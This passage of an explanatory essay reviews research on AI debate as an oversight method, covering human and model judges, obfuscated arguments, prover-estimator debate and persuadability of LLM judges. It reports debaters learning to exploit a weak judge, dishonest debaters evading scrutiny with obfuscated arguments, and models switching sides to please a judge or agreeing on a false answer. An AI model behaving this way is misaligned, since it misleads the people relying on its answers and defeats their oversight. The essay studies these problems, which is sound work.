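Wells and colleagues (2026) used debate to train models, rewarding debaters for convincing a weaker model that acted as judge. This raised accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

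### Human and model judges

In their own experiments, Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair over three rounds, using at most 100 words a turn. Across five experiments, 507 people judged the debates. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft have never existed. The table shows how often the judges chose the true statement.

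| Procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from debate alone and from both kinds of vote were statistically significant. But the individual judges in the second row started below 50 per cent, so guessing would also have improved their accuracy. The percentages imply that there were about 92 of these judges, and a group that size guessing at random would score at least 57.6 per cent about 9 per cent of the time. The group votes are stronger evidence that debate helps, though the best method still picked the false statement about a third of the time.

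Judges' confidence was a fairly useful guide to their accuracy. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3 per cent of judges were right after reading a debate. Among the 27.6 per cent who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, three-quarters were right.

Model judges benefited less. The next table shows the accuracy of six that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Model judge | Before | After |
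|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could improve their accuracy only a little, and a good case for the false statement could reduce it. The researchers also instructed models to hold false beliefs, to imitate people who are mistaken. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4 to 20 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13 to 8 per cent. This result is hard to interpret because a model that sticks to a false belief it was told to hold may just be following instructions.

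Adding more judges didn't help much when they were copies of one model. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer during discussion 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. If the resident wants a panel of models to judge the ward debate, she should use models from several companies and have them vote.

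### Obfuscated arguments

Bob could expose Alice's lie about the primes because he knew how many there were in each half. When the honest debater lacks such knowledge, a dishonest debater can give a long argument for a false conclusion, known as an obfuscated argument. Every step looks plausible, but at least one is wrong and neither debater can find it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who studied debates between people about counter-intuitive physics questions, described this problem in 2020.

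The honest debater can truthfully say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, the judge has time to examine one, and there is a 50 per cent chance that one of the steps is wrong. If the honest debater can only guess where to look, the judge will miss an existing mistake 99 per cent of the time. Finding nothing wrong should raise her confidence that the argument is sound from 50 to only 50.3 per cent (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99)). If the debater knew where any mistake was and directed her to it, finding nothing wrong would show that the argument is sound.

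According to Henselmans and colleagues, Barnes and Christiano also found that dishonest debaters avoided being pinned down and steered away from the weak parts of their arguments. A good opponent can expose this evasion, but an obfuscated argument is harder to deal with because the debater making it may not know which part is weak.

The problem could easily arise over P2, the claim that units with few births have worse outcomes. A statistical case for P2 might involve dozens of choices about which hospitals to include and how to adjust for differences between their patients. An opponent might be sure the result was wrong without being able to say which choice caused it. The problem doesn't arise when a single quotation can settle the dispute, as it often can in reading comprehension.

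### Prover-estimator debate

Part of the difficulty is that the original theory assumed an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points this out and presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly as problems get larger, even if the dishonest debater can use exponentially many.

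The same researchers addressed obfuscated arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In this protocol, the two models have different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims that would together support it.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says that it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach something that the judge can check.

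The estimator can therefore assign low probabilities to an argument's steps without finding the mistake. If the prover can't identify the wrong step either, it can't show which of those probabilities are too low, so it gains nothing by making the argument long and confusing.

The guarantee assumes stability, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the verdict on the main one. Some long arguments fail this condition. With ten independent steps, lowering each step's probability from 0.95 to 0.90 lowers the chance that all ten are right from about 60 to 35 per cent, so a difference in each step that is almost too small to argue about would reverse the verdict. The proof also doesn't show that real models would debate well under the protocol.

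### Questions without an agreed answer

A claim can be controversial and still have a known answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) used disputed claims about COVID-19 and the climate. The judges were people with mainstream or sceptical views and models given similar personas. As the title indicates, the results were encouraging, but the researchers hold that questions for such tests should be verifiable. The study therefore tests whether debate can overcome a judge's prejudices, which is a different problem from judging claims whose answers can't be checked.

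Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. Since nobody could say which side was true, they asked whether models argue better for the side they believe. They counted a position as a model's belief if the model kept it when they repeated and reworded the question. This left 145 questions, which four models debated with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge.

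All four debaters won more often when arguing for their own position. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but a simpler explanation is that the judge may already have agreed with the debaters. Language models learn from similar texts, so a debater's position may often be the judge's too. When both debaters spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5 per cent of its verdicts on average, whichever models were arguing. Even if sincerity does help a debater win, it helps just as much when the debater's position is wrong.

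When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing who had made them, it rated those against the model's own position as clearer and more relevant. The arguments that won debates were therefore not the ones it rated highest for quality.

The researchers also let models choose which side to defend after describing the judge's character to them. The models often abandoned their own position for one that would suit the judge, though they rarely did so without a description. This is a problem for the original proposal, in which debaters choose their own answers, because two debaters who know what the judge already thinks could agree on a false answer that suits the judge.

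### Advocates before a model judge

Legal disputes are a better guide to decisions on the ward, because someone has to decide them even when experts disagree. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 set-ups, using those models and others, decided the cases. The advocates were assigned sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if only the merits had mattered.

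The table gives results for five of the judges. The first column of figures shows how often the stronger advocate won in the most uneven pairing. The other columns show how often the verdict changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, and when the judge received only an argument against its initial view.

| Judge | Stronger advocate won | Changed with order | Changed after one-sided argument |
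|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The second and third columns suggest that GPT-5 nano couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones and decided partly at random, even though it looks like the most independent judge in the first. Gemini and GPT-5.1 seem to have made their own assessments, but the better advocate still won about 70 per cent of their cases.

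Some of that influence may be legitimate, since a good advocate finds points that a judge would otherwise miss. To test this, the researchers matched two copies of the same model against each other and gave only one the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, taking 51 to 68 per cent of trials, though usually the margin was small. Content therefore mattered, but the experiments can't show how much of the stronger advocates' success came from content rather than style. Human experts couldn't settle this either, as two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments agreed on only 100.

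If a hospital board asked a model to decide whether to close its maternity ward, the side with the better advocate would probably have an advantage unrelated to the facts about mothers and midwives. The board could reduce this advantage by having the same model write both cases and by swapping their order, and it should distrust any verdict that changed with the order.

### A debate about the ward

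Even then, nobody could check the verdict of a debate about the ward against a known answer, as researchers can in their experiments, so the board wouldn't know whether its judge was right more often than chance. Researchers also write their pairs of statements so that exactly one is true, but "close the ward" and "keep it as it is" leave out other options, such as keeping it for low-risk births.

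The decision also requires weighing several considerations. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a debate follows one line of argument, while many judgements combine several. They suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works well if the considerations can be added together, but it isn't clear how to add a fall in births to a longer journey.

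The four premises differ in how much a debate could reveal about them. P2 is most like the experiments with hidden texts, because the debaters could quote published studies that the resident hasn't read and she could check the quotations. For P1, they could show her the record of past births but not the births of the next ten years. They have nothing to reveal about P4, so how she weighs safety against a short journey would depend largely on her own values.

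On P3, neither debater knows more than the resident, and both know less than the ward manager. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that it is justified. Under that rule, a debater should win on P3 by pointing out that neither model has heard from the staff and that the resident could phone the ward.
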